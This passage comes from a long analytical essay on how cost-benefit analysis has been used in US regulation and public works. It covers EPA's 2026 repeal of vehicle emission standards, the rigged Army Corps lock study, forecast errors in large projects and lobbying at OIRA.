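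Whether that is right depends on why buyers offer so little. Tsai gives the example of a car that saves $100 of fuel a year for eight years, which is worth about $600 at a discount rate of 7%. A typical buyer might pay only $130 more for it. Suppose the technology adds $300 to the price, so the buyer refuses it, and the government then requires it. If the buyer hadn't thought about fuel, the rule leaves them $300 better off. But perhaps they had thought about it, and offered only $130 because the car accelerates more slowly, which bothers them as much as losing $470 would. They would behave the same way in the showroom, but the rule would leave them $170 worse off.

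EPA presented the two explanations, inattention and hidden drawbacks, as bounds. It wrote that both are probably present, and that attributing everything to drawbacks "likely underestimates the costs" of the repeal. In the six studies it reviewed, estimates of the share of future fuel costs that buyers took into account ranged from 16% to 101%. EPA described a disputed question fairly, but its description also means that it did not consider its own larger figures central estimates.

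Tsai accuses EPA of misreading the study behind one of the lowest of these estimates, 22%, because the study concluded that stricter standards had made the public better off by $83 billion. EPA did report that the study found a gain for consumers. It also cited an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, which found that better fuel economy slightly reduced consumers' welfare because they would rather have had more power. The research is consistent with some hidden drawbacks, but it hardly supports the assumption that they cancel out all the fuel savings beyond the first 2.5 years.

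EPA also made inconsistent assumptions. In estimating the cost of cleaner cars, it assumed that manufacturers would pay to keep performance the same, but in the 2.5-year scenarios it assumed that buyers lose performance or other features they value. Kenneth Gillingham of Yale and other economists told FactCheck.org that this combination makes the standards look too expensive. Jason Schwartz of New York University called it double counting.

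### What the agency left out

All eight results exclude damage to the climate and health. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) compares them with EPA's work under President Biden. In 2024 the agency estimated that its newest standards would prevent 8,225 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions by 2055, and in 2026 it estimated that the repeal would add 8,300 million. The estimates are close, but in 2024 EPA valued the climate benefits of the standards for cars and lighter trucks alone at $1.6 trillion, and in 2026 it gave the extra emissions no value.

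Because EPA still published the tonnes of emissions, anyone can roughly estimate the switching value, the damage per tonne at which the repeal's net gain disappears. The scenario most favourable to the repeal assumes cheap oil and counts only 2.5 years of fuel costs. Its net gain is $920 billion, or about $111 for each of the 8.3 billion tonnes, so the repeal fails if each tonne does more damage than that. Counting lifetime fuel costs instead lowers the threshold to about $30. (Discounting the damage from tonnes emitted in later years would raise both thresholds.) Both lie between the first Trump administration's estimate of $1 to $8 a tonne and the Biden administration's $190.

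Resources for the Future (2026) used its own model of the vehicle market to estimate the effects of the repeal between 2026 and 2050. It left out the heavier trucks, and found a net loss of $710 billion at a 3% discount rate:

| Group or effect | Gain or loss from repeal |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers' profits | +$864 billion |
| Consumers, before fuel costs | +$717 billion |
| Consumers, after fuel costs | −$170 billion |
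| Climate damage | −$1.4 trillion |
| Net result, counting consumers after fuel costs | −$710 billion |

EPA had assumed that manufacturers would pass on all their savings. In this model they keep a large part, so petrol cars become $1,808 cheaper instead of $2,400. Resources for the Future also directly estimated the hidden drawbacks of cleaner cars at $114 billion, whereas EPA's 2.5-year assumption implies $665 billion.

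The other main check came from a dozen researchers, who published *Correcting the Logic Behind the 2026 US Vehicle Emissions Standard Rollback* in *Science*. They found that the repeal would cost the country $670 billion, a figure Knowledge at Wharton publicised in December. They corrected how EPA treated fuel savings, technology prices and mileage, which lowered the estimated benefit by $1.5 trillion, according to AgriNews' *Trump administration relied on flawed logic to justify scrapping vehicle emission rules* (2026). One of the researchers, Antonio Bento, said the economic case for the repeal fails even leaving aside the environmental debate.

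The two losses look similar, but they don't confirm each other. Without climate damage, the figures from Resources for the Future show a net gain of about $694 billion, because manufacturers gain more than drivers lose. The case against the repeal therefore depends on climate damage in that model, but not in Bento's account. Critics who quote both numbers as one finding are reporting totals without the assumptions behind them, the same mistake they accuse EPA of making.

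The sizes of the main disputed choices are easier to compare side by side:

| Choice | Effect on the repeal's net result | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Counting 2.5 years of fuel costs, not the vehicle's life | +$970 billion | EPA, at 3% |
| Oil at $47 a barrel, not $91 | +$430 billion, or +$130 billion if only 2.5 years count | EPA, at 3% |
| A discount rate of 7%, not 3% | +$269 billion in the baseline, −$190 billion if only 2.5 years count | EPA |
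| Leaving out climate damage | +$1.4 trillion | Resources for the Future, light vehicles only |
| Assuming hidden drawbacks instead of modelling them | +$551 billion | Resources for the Future, light vehicles only |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together.

Harm to health would add to the losses. In November 2026, Resources for the Future estimated that repealing the greenhouse gas standards for light vehicles and power plants would cause about $780 billion of harm through extra air pollution. It also projected 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050, although that number includes changes to other vehicle standards that EPA had only announced. Neither figure measures the effect of the February repeal alone.

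EPA defended its analysis, telling the Associated Press that it had used established models and updated its assumptions about fuel prices and demand for electric cars. Some updates were necessary because Congress had ended the tax credits that made electric cars cheaper.

### In court

The repeal still faced legal action in October 2026. Health and environmental groups had also asked EPA to reconsider parts of it, in a petition published by Earthjustice. The agency's main argument is that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to limit vehicle emissions to protect the global climate. Harvard EELP's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) points to a possible conflict with *Massachusetts v. EPA*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2007 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act. If the courts accept EPA's reading, the repeal could survive even if its economics are bad.

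The figures matter more to EPA's secondary argument, that the standards impose enormous costs for no material benefit. *EPA's Repeal of the Endangerment Finding Will Cost Society*, by two New York University lawyers in The Regulatory Review, argues that the agency's own baseline contradicts that claim. It cites *Michigan v. EPA*, where the Court said that the costs an agency considers should include harm to health and the environment.

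### How far publication restrained anyone

The published analyses did not stop the repeal or determine the choice of London's airport. *Correcting the Logic Behind the 2026 US Vehicle Emissions Standard Rollback*, the paper in Science, describes how American presidents since 2000 have tightened, loosened, tightened again and finally abolished the vehicle standards, each supporting the change with a formal cost-benefit analysis. It attributes the contradictions to selective assumptions rather than new evidence. It also faults the Biden administration's assumptions about how buyers value fuel savings. This pattern is close to what Tribe and Self would have predicted.

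Posner's theory can explain part of the failure. In his account, the figures help a president control an agency that wants something different, but in 2026 the president and the agency wanted the same thing. According to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, the White House's regulatory office inserted 30 of the draft analysis's 63 pages in the last days of its review. The office used those pages to argue that buyers' choices reveal a dislike of electric cars. A president has little reason to punish an agency for assumptions that the White House supplied, so any restraint has to come from judges, Congress or voters.

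Those people did have evidence to use. Records of the review showed who had added the 30 pages. Economists criticised the draft in public comments, and EPA revised parts of its model before the final rule, though it kept the 2.5-year scenarios. Within weeks, journalists could find the $180 billion loss in the agency's own summary table. If EPA had simply announced that cleaner cars were too expensive, its opponents would have had to disprove the claim from scratch. Instead they could point to one assumption and say it made a $970 billion difference.

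Not everyone could take part equally. Any careful reader can see that $1.3 trillion in savings is not a net gain when the costs are $1.47 trillion. But judging why people undervalue fuel savings takes training in statistics, and nearly everyone who argued about it in public was an economist or a lawyer. Heinzerling's complaint about lay people therefore holds for the question that mattered most, as it did for the value of time in the airport inquiry.

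Outsiders could also check EPA's analysis more easily where the agency had published a number and explained it. They could recalculate the fuel costs from EPA's own tables, and they needed only a price per tonne to estimate climate damage. To estimate deaths from dirtier air, however, Resources for the Future had to model emissions from vehicles and power stations, then their effects on air quality and health. It published those results in November, nearly nine months after the repeal.

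## Which interests its use has served

Cost-benefit analysis can serve people in three ways. Its results can favour them, for example by justifying a levee that makes the owners of the land behind it richer. It can give them power, if nobody can build the levee until they approve the figures. It can also give them legitimacy, by making a levee they wanted anyway look like the outcome of a calculation. The results can favour one group while another gains power from the method.

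If a group did well under cost-benefit analysis, the method was not necessarily the cause, because the same officials might have favoured the group without it. The best test would compare similar officials who did and did not have to use the method, but hardly any of the research does this.

### Builders and landowners

In the 1990s the Army Corps of Engineers studied whether to spend about $1 billion lengthening seven locks on the Mississippi and Illinois rivers. A team led by the Corps economist Donald Sweeney found in a preliminary analysis that the costs would far exceed the benefits. The Corps moved Sweeney to another job, and in February 2000 he formally complained that senior officers were manipulating the study.

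The Army's inspector general largely agreed after a ten-month investigation. The investigation found that officers had ordered changes they knew to be mathematically flawed, and that the Corps had let shipping and farming companies calculate some of the benefits, according to the Associated Press' *Feds Find Army Corps Rigged Data* (2000). Government Executive's *Army IG says Corps of Engineers rigged data on huge project* (2000) quotes the inspector general's finding of "strong indications" that a bias towards large construction projects might extend throughout the Corps. The Corps depended on projects for its budget and treated the barge industry as a customer, according to *Pentagon Report Vindicates Corps Whistleblower*, a statement by PEER, the group that represented Sweeney.

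Much of the dispute was about N, a measure of how readily grain shippers would leave the river if barges became more expensive. If shippers have good alternatives, delays at the locks cost them little, so longer locks bring little benefit. Sweeney's colleagues set N at 1.5. In June 1999 Colonel James Mudd, the district commander, ordered them to use 1.2, which implied that shippers were less willing to leave and so raised the estimated benefits of longer locks.

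*Army Corps of Engineers* (2002), the record of a hearing by the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, includes Mudd's defence. He said the economists had picked 1.5 because it was the middle of an expert panel's range and gave believable results, while he had asked for a value based on a survey of grain shipments in Iowa. He also pointed out that the National Academy of Sciences had found serious faults in Sweeney's model, and that Sweeney would not use N if he could start again. The Army admonished Mudd but did not formally reprimand him, because it accepted that he believed in his method.

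The analysts' first answer went against the builders, so this case is mainly evidence about the officers. The method mattered too, because it let a $1 billion decision depend on a number that nobody had measured well, but it also gave Sweeney a specific change to expose. MPR News' *Locks and dams project moves ahead, hesitantly* (2006) reported that Woodley, the Army's civilian head of the Corps, still called the analysis "uncertain", and that some independent economists expected a return as low as five cents on the dollar. Congress authorised the seven locks the next year anyway.

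The Chehalis valley in Washington State allows a rough comparison, because two different sponsors studied dams there. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, published a history of the case:

| Study | Sponsor | Benefits ÷ costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1944 | Army Corps of Engineers | 0.65 |
| After a 1966 request | Army Corps of Engineers | 0.4 or less for every new dam |
| 2009 | Local flood authority | 2.02 over 30 years |

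The 2009 study counted $300 million as a benefit of two dams because the state would no longer need to raise a motorway that floods kept closing. Without that benefit the dams would have failed the cost-benefit test, and nobody had shown that the state would otherwise raise the road. The $300 million also looks high. The 2007 closure cost about $47 million in delayed and diverted freight, and floods closed the road four times in the 20 years to 2009. At that rate, similar closures would cost an average of $9.4 million a year, or about $184 million over 30 years at a 3% discount rate, though delays to other drivers would add to that. The study also left out the cost of carrying salmon past the dams by lorry.

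The authority agreed to pay its consultants $250,000 for the next stage, plus up to $230,000 if they had found no "fatal flaws" by then, and they found none.

The sponsor seems to have mattered more than the method, since both sponsors used cost-benefit analysis and reached opposite results. The comparison is imperfect because the studies covered different sites and the worst floods came after the Corps had done most of its work. Still, the Corps, which had a reputation for wanting to build, had rejected dams in this valley for decades because of their benefit-cost ratios.

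The Corps assessed projects one at a time, which favoured large structures. A single restored wetland or colony of beavers will usually fail such a test, even if many small measures together could replace a dam for less money. Comparing whole packages of measures would avoid this, so the fault lies in how the Corps chose which options to compare.

### Why big projects disappoint

Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, looked for bias on a much larger scale, using data on 2,062 public projects in 104 countries, finished or planned between 1927 and 2013. They compared the forecasts made at the time of the decision with the results. On average, costs exceeded the forecast for all eight types of project, by between 24% for roads and 85% for dams. Railways cost 40% more than forecast and carried 34% fewer passengers. Forecasts of benefits were fairly accurate on average for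 roads, bridges and power stations.

If passenger numbers are used to measure benefits, the average railway delivers 66% of its forecast benefits at 140% of its forecast cost, so its actual benefit-cost ratio is 47% of the forecast. A line with a forecast ratio of 2 would actually achieve 0.94 and should not have been built, but one with a forecast of 3 would achieve 1.41 and still be worth building. Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that the analyses are "worse than worthless". They can't establish that from their data, because they measured errors in the forecasts and not the value of the finished projects. They also had both costs and benefits for only 327 projects, and used the first year's traffic to represent all later years.

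Honest forecasts could produce some of this pattern. Suppose 100 proposals would each just break even, and the forecasts are too high for half of them and too low for the rest. A government that builds only those with a forecast benefit-cost ratio above 1 will choose the 50 overestimates, and all 50 will fall short of their forecasts. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge this problem but blame most of the error on planners' optimism and deliberate misrepresentation. They want forecasters to face penalties for bad estimates. Investors in a Sydney road tunnel went to court after traffic was less than half of what had been predicted.

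Builders gain when a government believes a cost estimate that is too low, whether the planner was lying or optimistic. But governments need forecasts of cost and traffic even when they don't do a cost-benefit analysis, and the study has no comparison group of projects chosen without one. It therefore can't show whether cost-benefit analysis let through more bad projects than politicians would have approved by bargaining. In 1935, members of Congress expanded a flood-control bill to include projects that the Corps had never assessed, and the bill failed because of the resulting dispute.

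### Whether the method favours polluters

When the method is applied to regulations, critics make the opposite complaint, that it finds too little benefit. Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002), in *Pricing the Priceless*, argue that it repeatedly gives biased results. Benefits are more likely than costs to go uncounted, because a firm can get a price for a filter but there is no market price for protecting a child's lungs from damage. Sinden (2019), in *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*, points to the warning in the White House's own guidance that a net-benefit figure can be misleading when important effects have no price.

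*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), by Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, compared predicted costs with later assessments for 28 rules. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated only three. Firms often find cheaper ways to comply once they have to, and predictions were especially high for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits.

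These overestimates of total cost support the critics less than they appear to. Estimates of the cost per unit of pollution control were often about right, and the errors went in both directions. The totals were too high largely because the rules had less effect than expected. If an agency expects 1,000 factories to fit a $1 million filter and only 600 do, the cost is $600 million instead of $1 billion, but the air also improves less than predicted. In such cases the agency overestimated the benefits too, so the ratio of benefits to costs may hardly change.

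The most influential evidence that regulation was wasteful came from John Morrall, an economist at OMB. In 1986 he published a table of 44 rules with estimates of the cost per life saved, which ranged from $100,000 to $72 billion. The highest estimate was for a limit on formaldehyde in the workplace. Supporters of stricter review cited the table for years, and Stephen Breyer reprinted a version in a book the year before he joined the Supreme Court.

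Lisa Heinzerling criticized the table in a 1998 article, *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions*. Many of the most expensive entries were proposals that had never taken effect, so dropping them would save no money. Morrall had also replaced some agencies' estimates of deaths avoided with lower ones of his own, and discounted future deaths at 10% a year. Discounting greatly raises the calculated cost per life saved for rules that prevent cancer, which may appear decades after exposure. Suppose a rule costs $5 million now for each death it prevents in 40 years. At 10%, each of those deaths counts as about one forty-fifth of a death today, so the table would show a cost of $226 million per life saved, compared with $16 million at 3%.

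Morrall could reasonably reply that people do care when a risk will reach them, and that counting every future death in full is also a choice. In 2003 he published a longer list, limited to final rules, and still found enormous differences between them. His work suggests that some rules save lives far more cheaply than others. Heinzerling objects to the conclusion that regulation as a whole was out of control, which depended on which rules Morrall listed and how he adjusted their figures. He chose the rules himself, but the discount rate was part of official method at the time.

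### Who meets the reviewers

Industry might also gain by lobbying OIRA. The Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favours stronger regulation, examined ten years of OIRA's work up to 2011. The group's president, Rena Steinzor, reports in The Regulatory Review's *Centralized Review Politicizes Protection of Public Health, Worker Safety, and the Environment* that OIRA completed 6,194 reviews, of which 1,080 involved meetings with outsiders. Industry representatives made up 68% of those attending under President George W. Bush and 62% under President Obama, while public interest groups made up 10% and 16%. Rules were 29% more likely to change if a meeting took place.

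Lobbyists may go to meetings about the rules that are most likely to change anyway. OIRA also records only whether a rule changed, so a punctuation fix counts the same as a weaker limit.

Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, used plagiarism software to compare the drafts that agencies sent to OIRA with the final rules. Of the 1,526 final rules they covered from January 2005 to June 2011, 126 had attracted lobbying during OIRA's review. The median lobbied rule changed by 11%. Holding other factors constant, each additional industry-only meeting was associated with 2.3 percentage points more change.

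Haeder and Yackee found no similar effect for meetings with only public interest groups, and the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* treats this as a sign that OIRA is biased against regulation. But the estimate for those groups was higher, at about 5 points per meeting. There were so few such meetings that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −1 to 11, so the result is too imprecise to show that OIRA ignores these groups.

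The software also can't detect whether a change weakened or strengthened a rule. In one case, drug companies asked for more time before a rule on an asthma medicine took effect, and got an extra year. Groups other than industry can also use the review. A union of administrative judges lobbied against limits on its members' discretion, and the final rule no longer set a minimum number of cases per year.

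In *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis Neutral?*, Driesen studied earlier research, a sample of OMB reviews, and the letters in which OMB urges agencies to act. He concluded that cost-benefit analysis had almost always worked against environmental protection. In *Influenced or Influencer?*, Cattaneo (2022) reviewed the studies of OIRA's meetings and found little evidence of improper influence. She adds that OIRA discloses its contacts with outsiders more fully than almost any other federal agency, so lobbying elsewhere may be harder to see.

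Haeder and Yackee's data count against blaming the method for all of this. About 82% of the rules they studied, and 53% of those that attracted lobbying, were not economically significant and needed no formal cost-benefit analysis. Lobbyists can use OIRA's power to hold up a rule whether or not anyone has calculated its net benefits. The reviewers Driesen studied also worked for a president with his own views on regulation, and he might have weakened the same rules for other reasons.

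### When the figures favoured regulation

The best-known case on the other side is lead in petrol. The Reagan administration, which distrusted regulation, had considered loosening the limits on lead in 1982. Three years later, EPA instead adopted a stricter rule than the one the administration had inherited, cutting the amount allowed in a gallon of leaded petrol by about 90%. A supporting analysis estimated that the rule would cost refiners about $600 million in 1986 and produce benefits of about $1.9 billion that year, roughly half from lower car maintenance bills and much of the rest from children's health. Counting the effect of lead on adults' blood pressure raised the estimated benefits to $7.8 billion.

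Ackerman, Heinzerling and Rachel Massey argued that officials would have made the wrong decision if they had relied on cost-benefit analysis when they first limited lead in the 1970s. The evidence of harm was then uncertain, and EPA acted as a precaution. A landmark court decision allowed this, as a speaker recalled in the Center for American Progress' *Putting a Price on Human Life* (2004). The three also thought the method would have led officials to approve dams in the Grand Canyon and reject a strict limit on vinyl chloride, a chemical that causes cancer in factory workers. A Cato Institute article replies that these conclusions come from the critics' own analyses.

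Both sides have a point about lead. The 1985 figures depended partly on blood tests showing that lead levels fell as refiners used less lead in gasoline. That evidence existed only because regulators had acted before they could price the benefits, and without it cost-benefit analysis would have been a poor guide. Once the data existed, the analysis served children by helping to justify much deeper cuts in lead.

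Official estimates also put the benefits of regulation well above its costs. In its 2017 report to Congress, OMB put the annual benefits of major rules from the previous ten fiscal years at $287 billion to $911 billion, and the costs at $78 billion to $115 billion. These totals cover only rules for which agencies had estimated both benefits and costs in dollars, and the agencies were assessing their own rules. A few large estimates also dominate the totals. GAO's *Analysis of OMB's Cost and Benefit Reports* (1999), by Congress's audit office, found that OMB's total for benefits had risen twelvefold in one year, almost entirely because of one EPA estimate for the Clean Air Act. The totals also don't measure the benefits and costs forgone when agencies weakened rules or never proposed them.

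Even so, such figures make it hard to argue that the method always helps industry. Joe Goffman, who ran EPA's air office under President Biden, said in Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* (2026) that the fossil fuel industry had spent years trying to keep the benefits of cleaner air out of the analysis. If he is right, the industry expected to lose when analysts counted those benefits.

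In *Retaking Rationality* (2008), Richard Revesz and Michael Livermore argued that environmental groups had lost by treating cost-benefit analysis as an enemy and refusing to take part. In their view, this had let industry and its allies shape the rules of the analysis for decades. For example, analysts looked for harmful side effects of regulations, such as people becoming poorer and spending less on their health, more readily than helpful ones. Revesz and Livermore wanted environmental groups to hire economists and fight over such assumptions.

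James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform rejects this advice in *The Progressive Case Against Cost-Benefit Analysis*, arguing that the method was designed to block regulation and that supporters of regulation defeat themselves by adopting it. But he also says that agencies in the first Trump administration sometimes could not produce an analysis showing net benefits from the repeals they wanted. If the method served only to block regulation, they should not have had that trouble.

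Revesz and Livermore's claim remains plausible but unproven, because nobody can rerun the 1980s with environmental economists taking part. The 2003 fight over the "senior death discount" is evidence against it, since protesters got rid of that assumption through public outcry. Taking part also costs money. Most visitors to OIRA under President Trump still came from industry, although public interest groups' share had grown since President Obama's first year, according to the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *Regulatory lobbying has increased under the Trump administration*.

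### Presidents and economists

Presidents gain power from OIRA's review of rules whatever the figures show. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking* notes that OIRA helps keep agencies' rules in line with the president's priorities. Eric Posner's theory that the figures help presidents control agencies suggests that OIRA should intervene most when an agency's politics differ from the president's. Haeder and Yackee tested a similar idea on rules from the Bush and Obama years and found no such pattern, according to their summary in The Regulatory Review, *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (2020). Under both presidents, OIRA changed rules from liberal agencies such as EPA more often and more heavily than rules from moderate or conservative ones.

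That could mean OIRA's economists are suspicious of environmental rules. But EPA also writes some of the most expensive rules in government, and expensive rules attract both lobbyists and careful reviewers. The study measured agencies' political leanings, but it can't separate the effect of those leanings from that of everything else that makes EPA's work controversial.

Presidents can also gain legitimacy. Wagner (2015) found that OIRA often suggests dozens of detailed changes to a rule, including to the agency's technical explanations, and that most leave no public trace. The public may then mistake a political decision by the White House for an agency's scientific judgment. Records from the 2026 repeal of vehicle standards did show who had added pages to the analysis, but Wagner's work suggests that this is unusual. The power comes from secrecy and the right to delay a rule, and a president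 could keep both without a cost-benefit requirement, but the technical form of the analysis makes the political changes harder for outsiders to recognise.

Economists gained jobs and influence when agencies had to produce cost-benefit analyses. The sociologist Elizabeth Popp Berman thinks economists also changed what other people believed they could reasonably ask for. Her book *Thinking Like an Economist* (2022) traces what she calls the economic style of reasoning from RAND and university economics departments into budget offices, new schools of public policy and the agencies themselves. People trained in this style asked whether a policy was efficient, and reformers who argued from rights, equality or universal access increasingly seemed naive, even to their own side.

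Pollution is one of Berman's examples. In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress treated dirty air as a wrong to be stopped and told regulators to protect health whatever the cost. By 1990 it was fighting acid rain by letting power companies buy and sell permits to emit sulphur dioxide. Berman argues that this way of thinking constrained Democrats more than Republicans, because Republicans used it only when it supported deregulation.

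Her historical evidence, drawn from several areas of policy, shows economists gaining permanent positions and proposals changing afterwards, but it can't easily show how far one caused the other. Inflation, business lobbying and conservative election victories pushed in the same direction in those years, and cost-benefit analysis was only one part of the style she describes. The narrower demand may also have achieved more. The acid rain programme cut sulphur dioxide at a much lower cost than most people had predicted, and a stricter bill might not have passed. The older kind of demand has survived where Congress wrote it into law, as with the national limits for soot and ozone.
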